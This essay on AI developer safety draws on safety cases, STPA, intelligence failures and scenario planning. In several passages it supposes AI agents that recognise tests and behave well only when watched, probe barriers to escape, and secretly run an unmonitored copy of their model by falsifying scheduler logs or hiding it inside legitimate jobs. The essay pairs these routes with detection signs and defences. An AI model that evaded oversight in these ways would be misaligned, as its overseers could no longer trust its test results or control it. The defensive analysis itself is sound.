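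Developers currently lack the years of practice with much the same equipment that the high-reliability organisations had. A carrier's crew launches the same few types of aircraft thousands of times, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. But developers can easily loosen the coupling. Pausing a test for a day is much easier than pausing an aircraft in flight, and giving each agent its own server removes one way for the agents' mistakes to combine.

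The two theories may also describe different stages of the same organisation. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Williams and Yampolskiy draw on earlier work that combines them: good habits keep a complex system safe for a while, everyday practice slowly drifts away from those habits, and eventually an unlikely event causes an accident that the organisation could once have managed. If so, a developer's good record this year may be weak evidence about next year, and outsiders would need to look for drift as well as accidents.

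### Arguing that a system is safe

Many industries try to prevent false confidence by making operators write down why they think a system is safe. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The idea spread after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

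Hawkins gives the example of a safety argument whose main claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins defines exactly what "adequately safe" and "routine use" mean, then identifies the hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. For each hazard, Hawkins claims that the risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, and divides the claims into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. Anthropic's August risk report contains a similar argument, with several lines of reasoning supporting the claim that the company had not overlooked severe misalignment.

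Leveson objects that people can construct an argument that almost anything is safe. In *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that people who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and interpret what they find accordingly. This confirmation bias doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

Her main example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that its safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless as a safety tool. In her slides, Leveson attributes the accident primarily to the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft.

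Defenders of safety cases accept part of her criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that companies only write safety cases after finishing a system, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They add that people could question the effectiveness of other safety activities in the same way. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. However, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew companies that had submitted the same case for the same equipment under safety-case rules and in civil aviation certification, and saw no systematic bias.

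The mailing-list reply makes a good point about documents, but it is weaker on the people who write them. A developer with a release date has a reason to find its system safe under any set of rules. The question analysts start from can still make a difference. Finding a problem is a success for an analyst asked "How could this hurt someone?" but makes the job harder for one asked "Why is this safe?"

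Hawkins proposes a method in which the writers of a safety case must look for reasons why each level of the argument might be wrong before they go further. In the example of a medical pump, they notice that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which nobody had listed as a hazard. They also ask whether the factory builds the pump as designed and whether patients use it as intended. For each challenge, they must answer it, change the pump, provide more evidence, or arrange to monitor the problem once the pump is in use. Independent reviewers check the result, and the writers record the challenges so that readers can see which ones they considered.

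An AI developer could use the same method. Suppose it claims that its agents can't reach the internet because they can only connect to a server that supplies software. An obvious challenge is to ask what else the server will do for anyone who logs in.

In *The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) doubted that review would help when the methods of analysis were inadequate. This is a serious worry for AI, because reviewers have no reliable way to tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) lists inadequate techniques as one of three dangers. The others are addressing the wrong risks and failing to explain the claims to the public.

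### Looking for the same drift in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies already face the pressures that preceded earlier disasters. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for caution on the next. Safety teams' findings may never influence release decisions, and developers largely write, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them. The closest parallel to this last problem is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

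They admit that this evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. They chose three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. A company that revises its safety policy may be growing careless or may be learning. To tell the difference, they suggest tracking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, which outsiders could do using published policies.

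Most of their proposed remedies aim to make companies prove that a release is safe, as NASA once required for launches. A company would need fresh evidence of safety before each wider release, instead of relying on the previous model's record. Safety staff could halt a release and would report to someone who isn't under pressure to ship it. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. They also want outside investigators as independent as the US National Transportation Safety Board. They think new rules alone would do little, because organisations can drift into unsafe practices while following every rule. OpenAI's instruction to pause when staff can't quickly show that a severe alert is false is a small step towards requiring proof of safety.

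For operators who want to search for specific weaknesses, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a method that Leveson developed. Her theory, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. The method based on it, STPA, has four steps:

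1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, including how they act on the system and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask what would happen if people failed to take it, took it when it did harm, took it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each of these mistakes could come about.

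In one example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded place. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and can adjust the agent or take it out of service. They might leave a failing agent running because they have come to depend on it or because they misjudge its error rate from the samples. They might also return it to service too soon.

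For AI, the useful idea is that every controller acts on a mental model of the system, which may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues list several ways this could happen: the AI may have behaved well only in tests, it may be more capable than the tests indicated, or the controllers' model may have been right once and gone out of date. They also describe people relaxing limits after a period without accidents, which is close to what happened at NASA. They suggest safeguards including regular audits of the controls and a formal check whenever something changes.

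Leveson reports that an STPA study of a US missile defence system found so many ways it might launch by accident that the military delayed deployment for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended. The result is impressive, though Leveson invented the method. The AI study is much weaker evidence because its example is invented and the team did not compare STPA with other methods. They considered only human controllers overseeing one AI system in ordinary operation, and left out teams of agents, the development stage, and the managers and regulators above the controllers. Their framework therefore doesn't yet cover the level at which NASA overruled the engineers, or a test in which hundreds of agents cooperate.

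### Where the comparison fails

Reactors and O-rings don't pursue goals or recognise tests. O-rings erode the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and engineers could remove a seal after a flight and measure the damage. NASA's evidence was sound, but people misread it. If an AI model recognises tests, the evidence itself may be misleading, so even people who read it carefully could become overconfident.

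Safeguards can also give less protection against an agent pursuing a goal than against accidents. Suppose a system has two independent barriers, and each has a gap on one day in 100. An accident that needs both gaps on the same day should happen about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years. But an agent that keeps looking for a way out can get through the first barrier when a gap appears, then wait for a gap in the second. This takes about 100 days per barrier, or 200 days in all. Safety engineers often rely on gaps rarely coinciding, whereas security engineers have long had to assume that someone is looking for them.

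For this reason, controls on people may be a better model than controls on reactors. Barrett and colleagues note that STPA was designed for systems that include people, whose thinking is also hard to inspect and who sometimes deceive their supervisors. Banks, for example, split sensitive jobs between employees and make surprise checks because they expect that someone will eventually try to steal. But the team also warns that AI systems may differ greatly from people in their speed and in how widely they could deceive.

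Some of the differences favour AI developers. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies employ large safety teams and know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough. Developers can also rerun an incident from a saved point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, while the engineers at Chernobyl could not safely rehearse a shutdown from a reactor's most dangerous state. An operator can test whether it can stop a copy of an agent in a dangerous situation, although the copy might stop more readily than the original if it recognises the exercise.

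## What is a failure of imagination, and can it be prevented?

An operator can rehearse stopping an agent only in dangerous situations that someone has thought of. A failure of imagination happens when an institution doesn't plan for a danger because the people responsible never pictured it concretely. The phrase is best known from the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and killed nearly 3,000 people. In the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the inquiry's 2004 report, the members sort the government's mistakes into four kinds:

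| Failure | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Leaders knew al-Qaeda was dangerous but not how many people it might kill, or how soon | A week before the attacks, the White House counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, asked the national security adviser to picture hundreds of dead Americans, not thousands |
| Policy | Presidents Clinton and Bush never mounted a major effort against al-Qaeda's base in Afghanistan | Neither acted against al-Qaeda after it bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000 |
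| Capabilities | Agencies relied on institutions built for the Cold War | Air defence planners considered hijacked planes only if they came from overseas |
| Management | Agencies did not pool what they knew or settle who was in charge | When the CIA's director wrote in 1998 that "we are at war", the head of another agency thought he meant the CIA, and CIA officials thought he meant everyone else |

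### What some officials had pictured

Several people in government had thought of aircraft as weapons before 2001. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 intelligence agencies received two reports they could not corroborate, one of a plan to crash a plane into the World Trade Center and the other of a plan to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city.

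That year Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to tell them when they could shoot, and there was no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, came closest to anticipating the September 11 attacks. In August 1999 they listed a suicide hijacking among the things al-Qaeda might try, but judged it unlikely. They assumed al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to free prisoners, and a suicide hijacking would leave no chance to negotiate. The CIA wrote no analysis of hijacking scenarios that might have tested this assumption. Military planners considered having a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon in an exercise about a war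 in Korea, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the main subject.

So the failure was mostly institutional. Individuals had the idea, but no agency had the job of working out what it implied. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his concern came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from intelligence warnings.

### Imagination as a procedure

The Commission wanted to make imagination a routine duty, so that it would not depend on someone having read the right novel. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence agencies had spent decades developing ways to avoid another surprise attack, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The methods had four steps in common, and the 9/11 Commission described how the government had missed each of them:

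1. Picture how the surprise could come. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed a suicide hijacking from the attackers' side. The Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown what the attackers lacked, which was someone willing to die who could fly a large jet.
2. Name the signs that would precede it. Suspected terrorists might train to fly large jets, for example, or try to buy flight simulators.
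3. Look for those signs. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in flight training in Arizona. In August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Nobody had asked the agencies to watch for such things, so the news did not change any warning.
4. Prepare defences. Airlines could have strengthened cockpit doors and trained crews for hijackers who did not want to negotiate.

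The Commission concluded that the government had not really tried the methods it already had. This is persuasive for the middle two steps, because the signs existed and had reached the agencies, but less so for the first, because the Commission knew in hindsight which kind of attack to analyse. In 1999 the same office would also have had to consider truck bombs, boats, poison gas and much else, without knowing which mattered.

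This invented example applies the procedure to a possible loss of control at an AI developer. The company lets several thousand agents maintain the software that runs its data centres. Its safety team decides to analyse one surprise, in which agents secretly start an unmonitored copy of their model.

The team first considers how the agents could run a hidden copy of the model. They would need its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), chips to run it on, and a way to avoid the logs. The chips are the hardest part because scheduling software records every job, so the agents would have to falsify the records or keep the job out of them.

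The team then lists the signs, such as a machine reading the weights when it isn't on the list of machines that serve the model, an agent editing the logging software, or the company using more computing than its records explain. Suppose hardware counters, which agents can't change, show two million chip-hours in a week, while the scheduler's records add up to 1.99 million. The missing 10,000 hours are enough to run about 60 chips all week (10,000 ÷ 168). To interpret the gap, the team needs to know how large it usually is. If faulty records normally explain up to 4,000 hours, a gap of 10,000 deserves an investigation.

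To look for the signs, the team has one engineer compare the two totals every Monday, and tests her by starting an unrecorded job without telling her. As defences, the team takes away the agents' permission to change the logging software and requires a person's approval before any new machine can load the weights. If the totals differ by more than 4,000 hours, the agents' work pauses until somebody explains the gap.

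This analysis covers only one route. Agents could also hide their copy inside a legitimate job, whose hours the scheduler would record as usual, so the team would have to analyse that route separately. The fourth step is also easy to neglect. OpenAI completed the third step with its alert of 27 June 2026 but did not complete the fourth.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Signs are hard to find even for people who know roughly what to look for. The attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, killed more than 2,400 people, according to The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. American codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages at the time, so some people later suspected negligence or even a plot by the president.

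Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, offered a less sinister explanation. The government had plenty of signals, meaning information that pointed to the attack, but they were mixed with noise, a much larger mass of irrelevant and contradictory information. Other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts. Earlier false alarms had made people less watchful, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. On this account, collecting more information would not have been enough, because it would also have added noise.

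Jensen, in *An Analysis of Failure*, quotes the 1946 congressional inquiry, which found that officials had divided Japan's moves into probable and possible ones. They thought a move south was probable and an attack on Pearl Harbor only possible, and they prepared for the probable move. But how much preparation a danger deserves also depends on how much damage it would do, and much of the Pacific fleet was in that one harbour.

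In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling included among the causes of surprise the dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He also thought people seldom rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, and by then it is usually too late.

### How hindsight makes warnings look clearer

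Wohlstetter remarked that a signal is always clear after the event, when everyone knows which disaster it pointed to. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning it happened. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the experiments that first measured it.

Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who read no result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read the false result that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who read no result.

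Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. Learning the outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the detail that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

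Knowing an outcome roughly doubled its odds:

odds in hindsight ≈ 2 × odds in foresight

If careful people would have given a danger a 10% chance beforehand, its odds were 1 to 9. Doubling the odds makes them 2 to 9, or about 18%. The effect was larger for less likely outcomes, which is a problem for inquiries because disasters are usually unlikely.

The doubling is only a rough guide. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021, and two later ones failed. But the evidence for hindsight bias goes well beyond this one design. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers about it, on subjects including medical diagnosis, auditing and terrorism.

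People have gone to court over what experts should have foreseen. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Bernstein et al. (2016) think hindsight bias probably affected the verdict. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

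Roese and Vohs argue that people should use what they learn from a disaster to make plans, but not to judge someone who could not have known it. The Commission's list of missed signs may therefore be useful for planning airport security but an unfair standard for judging the analysts of 2001. To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs suggest considering other explanations of what happened. An AI developer could also have staff write down how dangerous they think a test is before it starts, so that a later inquiry has their original estimate.

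In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) assumes that accurate signals always exist somewhere before a major failure. So it is fair to ask whether a warning was specific, reached someone who could act, and stood out from the others at the time. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one of tens or hundreds of thousands about terrorism.

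### Why Betts expected failures to continue

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that better organisation cannot prevent all intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and reforms weaken over time. He thought that in the worst failures analysts had usually found the relevant information, and that leaders had often dismissed a correct estimate.

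Betts also argued that the usual remedies cause new errors. Analysts who concentrate on the worst case, for example, will raise more false alarms. In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, warned of an attack that did not come. That October he rightly worried that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but he had lost the credibility to persuade his colleagues.

Another remedy is to have several advisers argue opposing positions in front of the leader. This can strengthen bad arguments as well as good ones, and a leader who isn't an expert may be unable to tell them apart. Appointing a devil's advocate has the opposite weakness, because even good objections are easy to dismiss when everyone knows the person would have disagreed anyway.

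Leaders can be misled by relying too heavily on either raw intelligence reports or finished analysis. A US Senate committee partly blamed the intelligence failure in the 1974 Cyprus crisis on officials who had relied on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. In October 1973, officials had largely made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because finished analysis played down the chance of war.

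It is also hard to tell which analysts are good. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. He boasted that he had been wrong only twice, but he had missed both world wars. An analyst who correctly predicts an attack may look wrong if the attacker hears of the warning and cancels the attack.

In a 2007 book, Betts still expected the best intelligence systems to have big failures, and he recommended small reforms over sweeping ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). His argument is a good reason not to promise an end to surprises, but it doesn't show that the number of failures is fixed. Many of his dilemmas involve a trade-off between two kinds of error, whereas some of the mistakes before September 2001 brought very little benefit in return.

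### Was imagination the real fault in 2001?

Late in 1999, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, picked up signs that men called Khalid and Nawaf might be planning something. They were Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future September 11 hijackers. The NSA could have found Nawaf's full name in its own database, but it thought its job was to answer other agencies' requests, and nobody had asked. The CIA learned that al-Mihdhar had a US visa and did not tell the FBI. In March 2000, the CIA received a report that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody at the agency noticed its importance.

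Officials could have passed on those names without imagining that aircraft might be used as weapons. In most of the ten missed opportunities that the 9/11 Commission lists, an agency similarly failed to share information or follow it up. FBI agents arrested Moussaoui, but the FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until 11 September, after the CIA's director already knew.

These management failures may not have been decisive either. The Commission doubted that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist would by itself have stopped the attacks, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives could not enter the country. Clarke admitted that his policy proposals would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted them immediately.

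The case for blaming a lack of imagination is stronger for senior leaders than for the agencies. Before September 2001 al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and the Commission thought that sending forces to Afghanistan must have seemed out of proportion. Leaders who had seriously pictured thousands of deaths might have pressed the agencies harder. Jensen quotes the Commission's summary, which calls a failure of imagination the most important one. That ranking is plausible for the presidents and their advisers, but a lack of imagination doesn't explain why an agency failed to search its own files.

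The government had also managed much better for a few weeks around the turn of the millennium. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 terrorists who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives from Canada, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. People were already nervous that computers would fail at the new year. Agencies that normally shared almost nothing sent information to local police and airport managers, and senior officials gave terrorism frequent attention. Then the government relaxed. In the summer of 2001 intelligence officials warned loudly that something big was coming, but they had no arrest like Ressam's to point to, and the government did not mobilise again.

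This suggests that the agencies could cooperate under their existing rules when they had a concrete case. The best argument for imagination exercises is that a detailed scenario might provide such a case before a real one occurs, though whether scenarios improve decisions is a separate question.

Imagining a danger is also not enough to make anyone act. Clarke's 1998 exercise found that the air force had no quick way to get the president's orders, but the problem remained. According to the World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021), warnings before the COVID-19 pandemic were vague about how lethal a pandemic would be and when it might come, and recommended little beyond taking the threat seriously. In Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to Congress, the witness agreed that imagination was important but added that security also depends on good judgement,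 ordinary police work and the sensible use of resources.

An AI developer should therefore end each analysis by naming who must decide what to do about it and by when. The developer also needs ways to pass on ordinary facts, such as that the agents at OpenAI had a message board.

### The cost of imagining too much

Every danger that an institution decides to watch for brings new signs to monitor, and each sign will sometimes appear for innocent reasons. Suppose each sign gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks, independently of the others. With k signs, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

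1 − 0.99ᵏ

With ten signs, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is about 10%. With a hundred it is 63%, so staff would be chasing a false alarm in most weeks and might start to assume that the next one was false too.

Weather forecasters know that false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes research that found more deaths and injuries from tornadoes where false alarms were more common. After a tornado hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the US National Weather Service found that many residents had stopped taking the sirens seriously. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, advises forecasters to state how uncertain each warning is and to explain false alarms afterwards.

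Imagination can also focus on the wrong danger. The 9/11 Commission found only one subject on which analysts had regularly used the methods for avoiding surprise: al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That worry was reasonable, but the hijackers used airliners. An AI developer might similarly spend months preparing for a model's dramatic escape while nobody reads the alerts from ordinary tests.

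People who have pictured a danger in detail may also become too sure that it is real. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A reviewer in The American Interest (2007) who had managed such estimates himself wrote that this one sounded much too certain for its evidence. Each day that UN inspectors found nothing should have lowered the analysts' confidence a little.

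An operator can limit these drawbacks by keeping a short list of signs and reviewing it regularly. A sign that has produced only false alarms may still be worth watching, because that is the record we would expect for a sign of a rare disaster. But if nobody can say what they would do when a sign appears, dropping it would leave more time for the others.

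## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Scenario planning means working out several different futures in detail and testing plans against them. It is one way to avoid imagining too much, because the planners stop at a handful of futures. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, cite a survey in which 38% of the 1,000 largest US companies reported using it by 1981. There is much less evidence that it improves their decisions than its popularity suggests.

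### From nuclear war to oil prices

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, tried to analyse nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought one, so he had no record to extrapolate from. Instead he wrote out, step by step, how a war might start and what each side might do next, and he borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making. French government planners were developing a similar approach around the same time. Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the idea for business in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

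Wack wanted to change how managers saw their business, and he thought it was important to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. For example, he pointed out that when heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream will flood within days.

Planners now use many versions of the method. Suppose a port authority must decide what to build for the next 30 years. In one common version, it would work like this:

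1. List the forces that could affect the decision, such as trade policy, the size of ships and the price of fuel.
2. Separate what is nearly settled from what is uncertain. Everyone who will retire in the next 30 years has already been born, for example, but nobody knows what tariffs will be.
3. Pick the two uncertainties that matter most, say whether trade grows or shrinks and whether ships get larger or smaller. Crossing them gives four futures.
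4. Write a story for each future, including how the world got there from today.
5. Ask how each project would do in each future. A rail link might be useful in all four, and a terminal for giant ships in only one.
6. Choose signs that would show which future is arriving, and watch for them.

The last step is close to what the 9/11 Commission wanted from intelligence agencies. The fifth step is the purpose of the exercise. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026), testing several scenarios lets leaders assess how robust their strategies are. A forecast instead encourages them to look for the best strategy for one future.

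### Did scenarios prepare Shell for 1973?

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut supplies during a war between Israel and its neighbours, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. Wack's team had shown Shell's directors a scenario of this kind the year before, reasoning that some producing countries already earned more than they could usefully spend and so would gain by leaving oil in the ground.

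The best-supported part of the Shell story is that its planners imagined the oil shock beforehand, but they weren't the only ones. In April 1973 James Akins, who handled energy policy at the US State Department, published an article called "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here".

It is less clear how far the scenarios changed what Shell did. The best-known account is a pair of articles Wack published about his own work in 1985, twelve years later. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, note that even Wack described a series of failed attempts before the scenarios affected the company's decisions. They started to work when his team fitted them to the worries of each group of managers, which took years.

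The hardest claim to support is that Shell then did better than its rivals because of its scenarios, since nobody can observe how it would have done in 1973 without them. Shell also had ample money, data and analytical talent, and long experience of political risk. Balarezo and Nielsen doubt that other companies could expect the same result.

Other success stories have similar weaknesses. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered futures without Enron and reduced their dependence on it, so the credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. The scenarios may well have helped, but a manager who didn't use them might also have worried about having one sponsor, and companies misled by their scenarios have little reason to publicise it.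 *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such accounts extremely weak as science and recommends studying the failures.

Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles and found only two that examined whether companies using scenarios performed better. One covered two British industries and found mild support for better financial results, but worse results on some other measures. The other relied on interviews with managers at nine companies, who were in effect assessing their own work.

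The scenarios were mostly futures people already had in mind, although the method is meant to help them imagine ones they would not otherwise consider. Balarezo and Nielsen describe a comparison of 13 scenario studies of Russia's future, nearly all of which offered a best case, a worst case, more of the same, and some regional variation. In another review, only half of 22 scenario studies included any sharp break with the past.

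### Why a detailed story feels likely

A scenario also has a built-in psychological problem, which is that adding details makes a story more convincing and less probable. Suppose the managers of an AI company consider this story about the coming year, with their best estimate for each part:

- the company's test environment has an opening that nobody has noticed (20%);
- if so, an agent finds it (50%);
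- if it does, the agent breaks into another company (10%).

The chance of the whole story is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. However high the later estimates are, the story can't be more likely than its first part, because it can't happen without it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and describe it as perhaps the simplest law of probability. People who break it commit the conjunction fallacy. A manager who has read three vivid pages about the break-in might put it at 5%, because every detail helps to explain how it could happen. Four such stories about different victims, at 5% each, would already use up the whole 20% chance that there is an opening at all.

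Professional forecasters make this mistake too. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, researchers asked two groups drawn from 115 professional analysts about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and the other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. But the analysts who read about Poland gave higher estimates, according to the LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, because the invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations.

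The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same problem when he asked political experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up or stay together, and various futures for Japan's economy. According to Econlib (2006), their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise on Canada and to 158% on average after it. Each route to a break-up had come to seem more plausible, and the experts had not lowered their other probabilities to compensate.

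The inflation was uneven, so dividing every estimate by 1.58 would not correct it. The experts raised their estimates for events that then did not happen, which made them less accurate. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, calls the evidence on accuracy limited, but adds that the inflation grew as scenarios became more detailed and was worse for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

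Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but they did worse in these scenario exercises, especially on their own subjects. The hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd possibilities protected them. An organisation that picks its most open-minded specialists for a scenario workshop may therefore get the people whose estimates the workshop will worsen most.

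### What the experiments found

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who has spent decades promoting scenarios, argued in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that the method works by using the fallacy to counter most people's overconfidence. A manager might be almost sure that next year's market share will fall between 18% and 22%, when a good forecaster would allow for 12%. A vivid story about a price war makes 12% seem possible, so the manager widens the range.

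In his experiments, which had no control group, MBA students gave forecasts and confidence ranges for matters such as profit margins, and the ranges widened after they had worked with scenarios. Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek ran an experiment with a control group, in which psychology undergraduates forecast such things as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had read scenarios became more confident. The results may differ because the MBA students knew more about their subjects, or because the earlier experiments lacked a control group.

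Small changes in the instructions also seem to matter. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker found that ranges could shrink when he asked people to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they didn't believe their own reasons. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports a controlled experiment in which people imagined extreme outcomes. Asking for "plausible" values produced much the same answers as asking for "probable" ones, but asking for "surprising" values produced more extreme answers. Workshop organizers could easily make this change, though more extreme answers are not necessarily better.

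Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning on people who make long-term investment decisions for a living. In three one-day workshops at US transport agencies, executives, planners and academics judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. They answered the same questionnaire at the start, at midday and at the end. In the morning, each participant joined a group that studied a single scenario, using a brochure and a specially made video, and voted on the investments with poker chips. In the afternoon, the groups compared their scenarios.

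Between the first questionnaire and the last, 55% of the experts' judgements changed at a state transport department and 70% changed at an ocean port. Overall confidence hardly changed, and at the port the average went from 81.1% to 81.4%. So if these experts were overconfident, using multiple scenarios neither cured their overconfidence nor made it worse.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, produced the most useful result. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The least flexible strategy received 65% of their choices before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

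These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies were using the answers in real planning. Some people would give different answers if asked the same question twice within a week, so the 55% and 70% could be partly noise. Noise is less likely to explain the shift towards flexibility, since random changes would not favour one direction so clearly. But a day of discussing uncertainty without any scenarios might have the same effect, and nobody knows yet whether the flexible choices will turn out better.

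Exercises with only one scenario can lead participants to plan for that scenario. The port's experts filled in a questionnaire at midday, after spending the morning on one scenario. When they changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest of the group.

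Success also makes people less willing to change strategy. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a multi-round business game in which the initially successful strategy stopped working. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the one that now worked. The exercise helped less with players who had done very well with the old strategy, who arguably needed it most. Switching was always right in this game, but real managers have to work out whether their strategy has failed or is only having a bad year, and the game could not test whether scenarios help with that.

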